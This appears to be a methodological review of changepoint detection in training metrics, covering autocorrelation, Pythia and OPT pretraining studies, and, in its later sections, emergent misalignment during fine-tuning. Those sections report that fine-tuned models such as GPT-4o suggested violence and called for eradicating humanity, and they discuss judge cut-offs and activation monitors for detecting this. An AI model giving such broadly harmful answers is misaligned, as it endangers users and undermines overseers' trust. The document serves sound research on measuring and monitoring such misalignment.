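Allowing for autocorrelation can also cause the opposite error, missing a real changepoint. Suppose a series of 100 checkpoints has independent noise with standard deviation σ and a jump of 4σ in the middle. A researcher who estimates φ before looking for changepoints will subtract the overall mean, leaving residuals that average about −2σ in the first half and +2σ in the second. Neighbouring residuals therefore nearly always have the same sign, and the estimate of φ is about 0.8, although the true value is zero.

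The jump is 20 standard errors if the noise is treated as independent, but only about three with φ = 0.8 and the inflated variance. Three standard errors is roughly the size below which BIC stops favoring a model with a jump, if the penalty counts the jump's position as a parameter. The jump itself raised the estimate of φ enough that it looks like ordinary wandering in correlated noise.

Fitting both together avoids this. A model with the jump and independent noise has a −2 ln L roughly 60 points lower than one with AR(1) noise and no jump, because AR(1) noise doesn't account for a series that moves once and then stays at its new level. The temperature record shows a milder version of the same effect. Once Shi and colleagues included the trend shifts, they estimated φ at only 0.058, which isn't significantly different from zero.

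Some researchers prewhiten the series by estimating φ and subtracting φ times the previous value from each value. Beaulieu and Killick tested this with a Bayesian changepoint method designed for independent noise. Prewhitening reduced the method's false alarms on series with a trend and autocorrelation, but also made it miss more real changes.

### Drift and jumps in one model

AR(1) noise always returns to the fitted mean or line, but a metric in training may wander without returning. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, allow for both:

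yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + ηₜ + δₜ

Here εₜ is AR(1) noise, ηₜ is a small random step with standard deviation σ_η, and δₜ is a jump, which is zero except at changepoints. The steps ηₜ add up to a random walk, so the underlying level can drift between jumps.

The DeCAFS algorithm gives a change of x in the level between neighbouring checkpoints a penalty of x²/σ_η² if the change counts as drift and β if it counts as a jump. It uses whichever penalty is lower, so a change is a changepoint only if it is larger than σ_η·√β. With β = 9, that threshold is three times the typical drift.

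This avoids the staircase that PELT fits to the ramp from 1 to 8. With σ_η = σ = 1, φ = 0 and a penalty of 5, following the ramp by drift alone gives an objective value of at most 7, compared with 14.5 for the best staircase, so DeCAFS reports no changepoints.

Romano and colleagues tried DeCAFS on about 4,000 borehole measurements, a type of data on which BIC finds far too many changepoints. Raising the penalty to allow for autocorrelation, a common correction, helped but still left noticeably too many. DeCAFS with its default settings gave a much more plausible segmentation.

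For checkpoints with independent measurement noise, researchers could set φ to zero, estimate the noise by repeated evaluation, and use the random walk to represent how the weights wander. They would still need a good estimate of σ_η, because a value that is too high makes the model count real jumps as drift, and one that is too low does the opposite. The model also has no separate category for a fast but smooth rise, so an S-curve that takes three checkpoints could easily appear as one or more jumps.

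### Simulating from a smooth curve

Researchers can check any of these methods for false alarms with the same kind of simulation as for PELT. When the noise is correlated, the steps are:

1. Fit a smooth baseline to the metric series, such as an S-curve or a spline.
2. Estimate the measurement noise from repeated evaluations, and the remaining variance and its autocorrelation from the residuals.
3. Generate 1,000 series by adding both kinds of noise to the smooth curve at the original checkpoints.
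4. Run the whole analysis on each series, including any detrending and choice of penalty.
5. Count the series in which it reports at least one changepoint. Their share is the false-alarm rate for that curve and that noise.

The second step is the hardest. A very flexible spline follows some of the random wandering, so its residuals have too little autocorrelation and the false-alarm rate comes out too low. A stiff curve has the opposite effect. Short series also bias the estimate of φ downward. With 20 checkpoints and a true φ of 0.8, the usual estimate averages about 0.63, even if the mean is constant. It is safer to repeat the simulation with several plausible values of φ and report the range of false-alarm rates.

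The changepoints a method finds in simulated series can also show where it is unreliable. Aghaei and colleagues fitted two joined lines to 1,000 simulated series with no trend or changepoint, and most of the fitted breakpoints fell in the first and last few years. They then excluded the ten years at each end from the search.

They also used BIC to compare the two lines with a single line. When the simulated noise had long-range correlation as strong as in real temperatures, BIC correctly chose the single line in 88% of the series without a bend. This fell as the correlation became stronger. If the trend had never changed anywhere, a false-alarm rate of 12% would produce about 2,400 false changepoints across the roughly 20,000 land locations they studied. They found a significant change across about half of the world's land area, far more than false alarms would explain. A team that tracks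 50 metrics through one training run with the same false-alarm rate should expect about six false changepoints.

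## Pretraining checkpoints: probe sharpness in Pythia and grammar in OPT

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) ran PELT on pretraining checkpoints from two Pythia models and reported a phase transition in one of them. The study draws on global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which a strong enough stimulus triggers a sudden "ignition" that makes information available to the whole brain. Rahbar asked whether information appears equally suddenly from one layer of a language model to the next, and whether this changes during training.

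### Measuring sharpness across layers

The index relies on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, for example to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Rahbar trains one probe per layer, plots its accuracy against the layer's depth, and fits a sigmoid like the one Löwe and colleagues fitted to people's accuracy. The sigmoid's steepness, β, is the Ignition Index. A high value means accuracy rises over a short stretch of the network. Rahbar fits the curve for several tasks and six levels of input corruption, which masks a share of the words, and averages the results.

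Depth replaces training time, so the transition width, 4.39/β, is a distance through the network. If depth is measured in layers, as in the paper's definition, an index of 40 implies a rise that takes about a tenth of a layer, which no fit could measure from one accuracy per layer. The paper's plots instead show depth as a fraction of the network. On that scale, an index of 40 means a rise over about 2.6 of the 24 layers in Pythia-410M, and any index above about 105 means a rise narrower than the distance between adjacent layers.

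Rahbar caps the index at 300 because the fitted value can otherwise grow without limit. In the main analysis of 12 fully trained models, 116 of 504 fits hit the cap. Most of these came from heavily corrupted inputs, where accuracy was near chance at every layer. When accuracy barely rises, the data hardly constrain the steepness, so noise can produce almost any value.

### A changepoint that depends on one checkpoint

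Rahbar measured the index at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000. Nearly all of these 19 checkpoints are about twice as far into training as the one before. PELT, with a minimum segment of three checkpoints, found a changepoint at step 256 in the 410M model. The mean index was 39.57 over the nine checkpoints before step 256 and 66.02 over the ten from that step onwards. PELT found no changepoint in the 1.4B model.

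In the 410M series, detailed in the appendix, the index starts at around 40 to 55, rises sharply at step 256 and peaks near 300 at step 1,000. From step 4,000 it settles between about 10 and 30, then rises slightly at the end. Rahbar thinks the peak is probably a fitting artefact.

The single value near 300 accounts for the whole increase. The ten values average 66.02, but the other nine average about 40, the same as before the break. At least five of the ten are lower than the earlier average. The index rose for a few checkpoints and then fell below its starting level, so comparing the two means gives the false impression of a lasting rise.

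PELT doesn't provide a significance test, but the reported figures are enough for a rough one. Splitting the series at step 256 removes only about 5% of its total squared error, because the second segment contains the peak and still varies widely. An ordinary t-test on the two segments would give a p-value above 0.3, even though this test overstates the evidence for a break that an algorithm chose.

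It is also unclear why PELT placed the changepoint at step 256. Given the values described in the appendix, placing it during the fall between steps 2,000 and 4,000 would reduce the squared error more. Rahbar's description of the analysis omits the penalty and segment cost, so the algorithm may have used a cost that also responds to changes in variance. Such a cost would detect that the index varied little before step 256 and a great deal afterwards. The changepoint would then show mainly that the measurement became more erratic.

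The result for Pythia-1.4B is just as hard to interpret. Its index is mostly near zero before step 128, with a spike to 135 at step 8. It then stays between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and is near zero from step 4,000 onwards. A level-shift model with a BIC penalty would normally report two changepoints when four high values in a row have low values on both sides. The lack of a detected changepoint is therefore not evidence that this series was smooth.

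Song and colleagues also used 19 checkpoints of the same model, Pythia-1.4B, and found an abrupt change between steps 256 and 512. The two results don't contradict each other, because the metrics measure different things, but citing only one would give a misleading picture of whether the model changed abruptly.

Measurement error is a more basic problem. To save computing time, Rahbar used only 200 sentences per task at each checkpoint. If all 200 served as test sentences, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the steepness of a curve fitted to such accuracies is much less certain than the accuracies themselves. The finished 1.4B model has an average index of 176 in the main analysis, but its last checkpoint has an index near zero in the training series. The two analyses may have combined tasks and corruption levels differently, but a gap this large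 makes a rise of 26 points in the smaller model hard to trust.

### What shuffled labels can validate

As a control, Rahbar retrained the probes for 11 of the 12 trained models on randomly shuffled labels, which no longer indicated whether a sentence was grammatical. The average index dropped from 113.1 to 11.8. This is evidence that the index depends on linguistic information in the activations and not only on the flexibility of the probes.

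In six models, including both models in the training analysis, the shuffled index was exactly zero for every task. This is odd because shuffled labels should leave accuracy near chance, and Rahbar attributes many of the fits that hit the cap of 300 to near-chance accuracy. The software may have handled flat curves differently for real and shuffled labels.

Even a perfect control of this kind wouldn't validate the changepoint, because the control compares real labels with shuffled ones in finished models, while the changepoint depends on the order of values within one training run. A measure could pass the control and still be too imprecise to detect a small change during training.

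Rahbar could test the changepoint by probing each checkpoint several times with fresh sentences and checking whether the spread between repeats is smaller than the supposed rise. An easier test would be to remove one checkpoint at a time and rerun PELT. If the changepoint disappears when step 1,000 is removed, it depends on that single checkpoint.

### The learning rate was still rising

Most training runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. Pythia's warm-up lasted 1,430 steps, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026). Both step 256 and the interval that Song and colleagues single out fall within the warm-up.

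If the learning rate rose linearly, as is usual, it was at 18% of its peak at step 256 and 36% at step 512. The sum of the learning rates up to a given step roughly measures how much training the weights have received, and this sum quadrupled between the two checkpoints. A metric that improved steadily with the amount of training would therefore improve faster and faster over these steps, even without any reorganisation inside the network.

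The warm-up doesn't begin or end at step 256, so it can't explain a kink at exactly that point. It is a more plausible explanation for a broad acceleration, and checkpoints this widely spaced could show little more than that.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train the same model with different warm-ups. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) describes a suitable design, although it studies the final loss, not changepoints. Within each of its families of Llama-style models, only the warm-up length varies, and the learning rate stays constant after the warm-up. There is reason to expect an effect, because *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) reports that a 500-step warm-up led to faster convergence and a lower validation loss than a 100-step warm-up or none.

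Suppose a longer warm-up delayed the change in the index to a later step, but the change always came at about the same sum of learning rates. The change would be real, but the step count would be a poor measure of its speed. If instead a kink appeared wherever the warm-up ended, the schedule would be the likely cause.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in their study of Pythia by starting late. The measurements at each checkpoint use the five preceding weight changes, so they start at step 7,000, where those changes go back only to step 2,000. This approach doesn't work for studying the warm-up itself.

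### Grammatical preferences in OPT

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, used two changepoint detectors to find when a model begins to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They trained a small model with the architecture of Meta's OPT on 100 million words of text and tested each checkpoint on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 datasets that each cover one grammatical contrast in 1,000 sentence pairs.

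Their metric is based on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It is low when the model gives a sentence a high probability. For each dataset they compute

gap = log(sum of perplexities of the grammatical sentences) − log(sum of perplexities of the ungrammatical ones)

A negative gap means that the model favours the grammatical sentences overall. Because the gap is continuous, it can show a growing preference before accuracy changes. But a few sentences with very high perplexities can dominate the sums. For example, the grammatical sentence might have a perplexity of 50 and the ungrammatical one 100 in each of nine pairs, but 5,000 and 1,000 in a tenth. The sums are then 5,450 and 1,900, so the gap is positive even though the model is right in nine of the ten pairs.

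Manna and colleagues sorted the datasets by the average gap over the first 30% and the last 30% of checkpoints. In 34 datasets the model favoured the grammatical sentences in both periods, and in 24 it favoured the ungrammatical ones in both. In nine it switched from favouring the ungrammatical sentences to favouring the grammatical ones, and no dataset showed the reverse.

Manna and colleagues suspect that misleading word pairs cause many of the lasting errors. For example, the model should prefer "Patrick is irritating to talk to" over "Patrick is about to talk to". But in a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a model that has learned little more than which words often follow each other will favour the wrong sentence. They considered 14 of the lasting errors suitable tests of this explanation and judged by hand that 12 fit it.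 They planned a systematic test with a word-pair model.

### How the two detectors work

The first detector is a version of the cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM. For every candidate position t in a series of T checkpoints, Manna and colleagues compute

|mean of the values after t − mean of the values up to t|

and report the position where this is largest. They exclude a small fraction of the checkpoints at each end.

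This trimming is necessary because the formula gives every position the same weight. PELT's squared-error criterion in effect multiplies the squared difference by t(T − t)/T, which favours positions with plenty of data on both sides. Without that factor, both noise and the shape of the curve can push the detected changepoint towards the ends of the series. On the ramp from 1 to 8, the difference between the two means is 4 at every position, so the slightest noise determines which one is chosen. The difference is always largest at the earliest permitted position if a rise slows down over the checkpoints, and at the latest if it speeds up.

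The second detector comes from ruptures, a software library by Truong and colleagues. Manna and colleagues trimmed both ends of the series and used the same kind of cost function as Kopteva, one that responds to any change in the distribution of values. They say they searched with binary segmentation or PELT, and they specify binary segmentation in a footnote. The detector reports one changepoint per dataset, or none if no split is good enough.

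### Where the detectors disagree

For the 34 datasets that the model got right throughout, the average changepoint is step 7,351 by CUSUM and step 6,234 by ruptures, which are fairly close in a series that runs to step 30,800. The two methods agree less well on individual datasets, whose results also give the medians below.

| Pattern | Datasets | CUSUM average | CUSUM median | ruptures average | ruptures median |
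|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 1,250 | 6,234 | 6,850 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 20,000 | 6,994 | 6,850 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 1,250 | 6,798 | 6,850 |

In the first group, CUSUM puts 23 changepoints at step 3,050 or earlier, two at step 6,350 and nine at step 20,000 or later. The average is step 7,351, but CUSUM finds no changepoints between steps 6,350 and 20,000. The detectors never pick the same checkpoint for a dataset in this group of 34, and their changepoints are on average about 7,600 steps apart, a quarter of the series.

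Many of the CUSUM results look like the edge effect described above. In 18 of the 67 datasets, the changepoint is at step 350. This is the earliest changepoint CUSUM reports in any dataset, and probably the earliest the trimming allowed. A gap that opens quickly and then levels off would produce this clustering at the earliest step.

The ruptures results have a different problem. They fall on only five steps: 3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 and 9,750. CUSUM reports changes at steps 6,350 and 7,650, so there were saved checkpoints in between. By default, ruptures tests only every fifth position in a series, which is probably why it skipped them. If so, step 9,750 may have been the last position it tested, and it could not have reported a later change, however clear.

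Manna and colleagues conclude that the model goes through a critical phase of structure formation that culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000. But CUSUM, their main method, places only two of the 67 changepoints in that window. They chose CUSUM because it separated the three patterns more clearly, and then report that the patterns differ significantly in their timing (p = 0.0006). This result is partly circular, because they picked the detector that showed the difference and because they defined the patterns by the sign of the same gap early and late in the series. A dataset that switches sign is bound to have a later changepoint by many methods.

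The stronger evidence for early structure doesn't depend on the changepoints. In 58 of the 67 datasets, the gap had the same sign in the early and late checkpoints. This supports the idea that many preferences form early and persist, but doesn't show that they form suddenly. Manna and colleagues also point out that the sizes of the attention weights begin to differ between layers around steps 4,000 to 6,000. This is suggestive, but the weights and the grammatical preferences come from one run and share its schedule.

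That schedule is unusual because the warm-up lasted 32,000 steps, longer than the whole series, so the learning rate was still rising at the last checkpoint. If it rose linearly, the first 6,000 steps make up 19% of the series but only 4% of the summed learning rate, so the "early" phase covers even less of the training than its step count suggests. The series also has no data on how the model behaves at a steady learning rate.

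### What the gaps between checkpoints hide

As with Song and colleagues' result, the gap between neighbouring checkpoints limits how precisely we can tell when a change happened and how long it took. In Rahbar's series, a change reported at step 256 could have happened any time after step 128. A change reported at step 143,000 could have taken as many as 79,000 steps, more than half of the run.

PELT and similar detectors ignore these gaps, so uneven spacing can also make a steady rise look like a jump. Suppose a noiseless metric rises at a constant rate from 0 at the start of Pythia's training to 100 at step 143,000. At the fourteenth of Rahbar's 19 checkpoints, it would still be below 3, and its last four values would be 11, 22, 45 and 100. If each segment must contain at least three checkpoints, the best single break falls at step 32,000 and reduces the squared error by 69%. A researcher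 who looked only at the PELT output would conclude that the metric stayed flat and then jumped.

The opposite error is to call a change sudden because the plot is too coarse or too compressed to show how long it took. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracks how well Pythia-1B handles subject–verb agreement. Accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, which the paper calls a significant phase transition. That rise lasted from about step 64 to about step 2,000, a thirtyfold increase in training. The paper also notes that the model learned some kinds of agreement, such as irregular plurals, before harder ones. If a model learns each skill quickly but at different times, its average accuracy can still rise gradually.

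Their result is also relevant to the Ignition Index, which uses some of the same agreement tests. Eight of the nine checkpoints before Rahbar's changepoint are from step 64 or earlier, when Pythia-1B still scored close to chance. If the 410M model learned at a similar pace, it had learned almost no grammar in the segment before the changepoint.

### Where to put extra checkpoints

The easiest way to get more measurements is to use checkpoints that already exist. EleutherAI saved Pythia's weights every 1,000 steps from step 1,000, and Rahbar used only eight of those 143 checkpoints. The unused ones include 78 between steps 64,000 and 143,000. Measuring the unused checkpoint at step 3,000 would help show how quickly the index fell after its peak.

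Pythia has no saved checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, so researchers would have to repeat the first 512 steps of the run, which are less than 0.4% of its training. Saving the weights every 8 steps between 256 and 512 would add 31 checkpoints, about 12 of which would fall within a transition 100 steps wide. The new run should use the same starting weights, data order and schedule. Small differences in computer arithmetic can still make it diverge from the original, so the researchers should check that it reproduces the original measurements at steps 256 and 512.

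Researchers planning a new training run can choose the checkpoint spacing in advance. They need perhaps four or five checkpoints within a transition to estimate its width, so the spacing should be no more than a quarter of the shortest width they want to measure. Manna and colleagues saved fewer checkpoints later in training because storing the weights takes so much space. Researchers can avoid most of this storage by running the evaluation during training and keeping only the result, but then they cannot go back and measure something else.

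It makes sense to add checkpoints where a first, coarse series changed most, but researchers should also add some where it seemed flat, or they may describe one rise in detail and miss another. Evenly spaced checkpoints are safest for a detector that ignores spacing. If the spacing has to be uneven, the statistical model should use the actual step or token count, as segmented regression and smooth curves do.

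### Which events to mark

Every plot of a metric series should show when the training conditions changed. The obvious events are the end of the warm-up and any later drop in the learning rate, but changes in batch size can be just as misleading. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a run that processed 1,024 sequences per step for the first 19,076 steps and 2,048 after that. If a metric rose at a constant rate per token, its slope per step would double at step 19,076. Segmented regression would correctly find a breakpoint there, but plotting the metric against tokens would remove it.

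Changes in the data also matter, including when a model starts to repeat its training text. Manna and colleagues trained for 20 passes over their 100 million words. If the software packed the text into full blocks, each step processed about 33,000 tokens, and the second pass began between steps 3,000 and 5,000. That is close to the supposed critical phase, so it would be worth checking whether the phase moves when the corpus is larger.

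Some apparent changes come from joining data from different training runs. Manna and colleagues ran the same training configuration repeatedly with different saving intervals, so their checkpoints may come from several runs, and a small difference between runs would look like a jump at the join. Wang and colleagues found such a join in the public loss record of Pythia-410M, which switches from one run to another at step 35,000. They found that the losses differed by at most 0.019 where the two runs overlap.

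Wang and colleagues also found a faulty checkpoint in Pythia-1B. The file for step 116,000 appears to contain weights from a different run, because the weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are almost identical to each other but not to those at step 116,000. A detector without a minimum segment length could report two changepoints there, and both would correctly describe the files. They excluded every measurement that used this checkpoint.

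## Emergent misalignment in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs are much shorter than pretraining runs, often only a few hundred steps, so researchers can save checkpoints every few steps, which should make it easier to tell a jump from a gradual rise. Much of the debate about abrupt change in fine-tuning concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data starts to give harmful answers in unrelated areas.

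Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect more strictly. Fine-tuning must cause the harmful answers, the question and the harmful content must both lie outside the training topic, and the change must not simply be a loss of ability. Under this definition, a model trained on bad medical advice isn't emergently misaligned just because it gives more bad medical advice.

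### The claim of an established phase transition

The main evidence in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, the May 2026 paper that calls these transitions established, comes from Edward Turner and colleagues. They found that models learn the directions for misalignment in a narrow window of training. The window appeared in models of several families and sizes, so it is probably not a quirk of one run. But the May paper doesn't report that the window is narrower in larger models.

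The paper also proposes an explanation for the transition, which supposedly happens when a network's "self-referential coupling" (the influence of its internal model of itself on its own dynamics) passes a critical value. The paper defines this value as the weakest coupling at which a measure of self-prediction reaches 0.5 and a measure of causal influence reaches 0.1. Both measures could rise smoothly through these cut-offs, so passing the critical value needn't involve an abrupt change. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet estimated the two measures over the full training of a current frontier model.

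### Alternating harmful and safe data

In July 2026, Rao and colleagues published a test of how robust emergent misalignment is. They froze the 14 billion weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained adapters, which are small trainable additions. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions it can use to change a layer. They used a single rank-1 adapter in some runs and rank-32 adapters throughout the network in others.

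The training data consisted of 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Each run had three phases of roughly 700 steps, either risky–safe–risky or safe–risky–safe. If a sharp internal change causes misalignment, a similar change might accompany each later switch in behaviour.

To look for such changes, Rao and colleagues used the local cosine measure described earlier. If vₜ is the adapter's weight vector at step t, then

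c(t) = (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)·(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ) / (|vₜ₋₅ − vₜ|·|vₜ₊₅ − vₜ|)

As before, −1 means a straight path and +1 a complete reversal.

The cosine can spike even when the path hasn't changed direction. Suppose each 5-step move combines steady movement of length d with a random step of length e. With thousands of weights, the random steps are almost at right angles to each other and to the steady movement, so the cosine is about −d²/(d² + e²). When d and e are equal, it is −0.5. If the steady movement then slows by half, the cosine rises to −0.2. Rao and colleagues left out points where the weights had moved less than 0.0035, which removes the noisiest values but doesn't fully solve this problem.

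The spike near step 200 came in the first risky phase, but the rate of misaligned answers did not change with it. The cosine also rose and fell repeatedly in every phase, with larger swings in later ones. Rao and colleagues concluded that the cosine offered little insight into the model's behaviour.

They also reported that the misaligned model became much safer after only 40 safe examples, or 5 steps, and stayed safe when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky data could misalign the recovered model again. The recovery was therefore abrupt mostly because of the difference in length. A changepoint test on the original series could have confirmed that the rate fell suddenly, but it couldn't have identified this cause.

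### How much the test can rule out

The results weaken the claim that a spike in the cosine is a reliable sign of misalignment. They are much weaker evidence about whether misalignment itself begins abruptly. Rao and colleagues tested one model, mainly on one dataset, and judged the curves by eye rather than running a changepoint test or estimating the transition width.

They also don't make clear how often they measured behaviour. They saved the weights every 5 steps but say they evaluated "every 25th checkpoint", which would be every 125 steps, or about five times per phase. Yet they report a recovery at step 5. They may also have tested some early checkpoints, or they may have meant every 25 steps.

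Testing every 25 steps instead of every 125 would make it much easier to recognise a jump that coincided with the spike near step 200. With tests every 125 steps, the nearest ones would be at steps 125 and 250, so a jump at step 200 would look the same as a steady rise between them.

The comparison has two further problems. The spike comes from a run with the rank-1 adapter, but the misalignment rates that Rao and colleagues cite alongside it come from the rank-32 setting. And if they computed the cosine separately for each phase, as their plots suggest, it would miss a reversal at step 0, when the data switched and a reversal seems most likely. The first value in a phase is at step 5, and it compares the path from step 0 to step 5 with the path from step 5 to step 10.

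### Sampling error in judged answers

If the true misalignment rate is 20% and a checkpoint's 400 answers are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a rise of 5 points between neighbours is not quite significant at the 5% level. In a series of 30 such checkpoints with no real change, the largest difference between neighbours would typically be about 6 points.

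The standard error is larger when answers to the same question are similar. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 answers per question and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 5.9, which raises the standard error from 2 points to about 4.9.

This larger figure applies to claims about how the model would answer other questions of the same kind. When researchers ask the same eight questions at every checkpoint, stable differences between the questions largely cancel out when the checkpoints are compared. But a change in the answers to only one or two questions can still look like a broad shift, which is a good reason to plot each question separately.

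The choice of questions can matter more than sampling error. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that training GPT-4o on insecure rather than secure code lowered its average alignment score by 32 points on "What is your wish?" but by 2 points on a question from someone who has had enough of their husband. The paper also notes that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing which gave interesting answers. The misalignment rate was 20% on those eight and 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

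### How a cut-off can create a jump

Rao and colleagues apply a cut-off of 30 out of 100 to the judge model's alignment scores, and this cut-off can make a gradual shift look abrupt.

Suppose the average alignment score falls steadily from 90 to 10 over 80 steps, and the scores at each checkpoint are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. If answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, the misalignment rate reaches 10% when the average is 36.4 and 90% when it is 23.6. The rate therefore has a transition width of about 13 steps, while the average takes 64 steps to cover the middle 80% of its fall. With a cut-off of 50, an equally sharp jump would appear 20 steps earlier.

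A cut-off for counting answers as harmful can make smooth drift look abrupt when all the answers get slightly worse together. If a growing share of answers instead switches from clearly safe to clearly harmful, the cut-off has little effect, because few scores lie near it. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by plotting the full distribution of scores at each checkpoint.

Reporting the average score helps, but it doesn't solve the problem if the judge gives mostly extreme scores. In a validation sample for *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, GPT-4.1-mini scored 81% of answers either 0 or 10 on a 0-to-10 scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 39% of the same answers. A judge that scores this way may effectively apply a cut-off before the researcher does.

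The coherence cut-off can also distort the curve. If fine-tuning makes harmful answers incoherent, they stop counting as misaligned, and the misalignment rate may fall even though the model hasn't become safer.

Domingues and colleagues reduce some of these problems in their benchmark, EMERGE. It has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and computes each score from the judge's probabilities for all possible numbers instead of a single sampled number. They also tested how far the ranking of models depends on the cut-offs. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed in which behaviours had become worse. A single metric series could hide such differences, for example if deception jumped early in a run and toxic answers increased slowly later. Domingues and colleagues compared models only before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether this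 happens.

### Task learning before misalignment

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* examines whether models learn to write insecure code before they become broadly misaligned. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each of 12 open models on insecure code and a matching copy on secure code. Most models had two runs with different random seeds. At each checkpoint, both copies completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions.

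Seven of the 23 runs became significantly misaligned by the end. For these, the paper reports a "safe step", the latest checkpoint at which the two copies didn't differ significantly (p ≥ 0.05). At that step, the runs had completed 93% of task learning on average, with individual runs ranging from 75% to 100%.

The paper reports that checkpoints were 5 steps apart, but the seven safe steps are 8, 8, 12, 24, 28, 32 and 36, all multiples of 4. The spacing was therefore probably 4 steps, at least in these runs. At that spacing, which is a tenth of the 40-step run, a change that took 2 or 3 steps would look the same as an instantaneous one.

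The safe step is also a poor measure of when the change began. A real difference can exist before it is statistically significant, and the step at which it becomes significant depends on how many answers the researchers collect. Suppose the difference between the two copies grows steadily from zero to 0.6 standard deviations over 40 steps. It would typically become significant around step 7 with 720 independent answers from each copy, but around step 21 with only 80.

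Precision varied a lot between the runs. A final difference of 1.34 points on the ten-point scale wasn't significant in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (p = 0.205), while a difference of 1.02 points in a run of Qwen3-235B was highly significant (p < 0.001). Choosing the latest non-significant checkpoint also biases the apparent onset towards later dates, because a single chance dip can postpone it.

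This method estimates when a change began but doesn't test whether it was abrupt. The change looks abrupt in one plotted run of DeepSeek-V3.1, where the difference in scores stays near zero until step 8 and then worsens sharply. The researchers could test this by fitting a sigmoid to the difference and reporting its transition width with a confidence interval.

The order of events also depends on the training data. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and none had a safe step after step 4. On average, only 39% of the total reduction in training loss had occurred by then. The paper attributes this to the close connection between bad medical advice and test questions about harm and safety. Under Domingues and colleagues' definition, some of these harmful answers might not count as emergent misalignment.

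Another experiment suggests that much of the underlying change can happen well before the ordinary test detects it. The researchers gave models from their safe steps instructions designed to provoke harmful answers, such as telling them to be evil. Qwen3-235B then gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the copy trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't show this pattern, so the finding may not hold for every model.

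### Hallucination before malicious answers

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) measured behaviour much more often in *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop study at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in six runs, using normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of medical or mathematical data. They evaluated a checkpoint every 2 steps, giving 210 to 281 checkpoints per run. GPT-4.1-mini scored answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (made-up facts) and "evil" (an intention to harm or manipulate). As in EMERGE, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, and didn't use a cut-off to convert the scores into a rate.

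In the medical runs with misaligned data, hallucination rose from step 2 and malicious answers appeared later. Park and colleagues report a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints and suggest using hallucination as an early warning. In the mathematical runs, hallucination also rose, but the evil score stayed below 1, so the warning would have been a false alarm.

The lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints is hard to reconcile with their other figures. At 2 steps per checkpoint, it would be 36 to 44 steps, but they date the onset of malicious answers to steps 14 to 16, so hallucination can have started at most 16 steps earlier. The onsets they describe are only about 6 or 7 checkpoints apart. They may have measured the lead between other points on the two curves, such as the peaks, but the approximate peak positions they give don't clearly support it either.

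The early hallucination may also be less surprising than it sounds, because a model trained on false medical answers is learning to state falsehoods. Malice is further from that task. The order would then resemble the one in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, where the models learned the task first and generalised later.

According to the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment*, misalignment "evolves gradually", but the evil score in the run with strongly misaligned medical data reached 47 by step 20, only two or three checkpoints after its onset. This is a rapid rise in a run of several hundred steps. Park and colleagues had a checkpoint every 2 steps, so they were well placed to estimate the width of the rise, but they report only onsets, peaks and the time between them. They therefore date two changes without testing whether either was abrupt.

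### Monitoring activations

Nghiem and colleagues developed their activation monitor on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. To find the direction for each of the seven traits, they gave the original model five instructions that expressed the trait and five that contradicted it, pairing each instruction with 30 questions. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of instructions.

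A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, converts the drift along the seven directions into a predicted misalignment rate. Nghiem and colleagues trained the forest on four datasets and tested it on three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its measured rate was above 6%, and the monitor raised the alarm if the predicted rate was above the same threshold.

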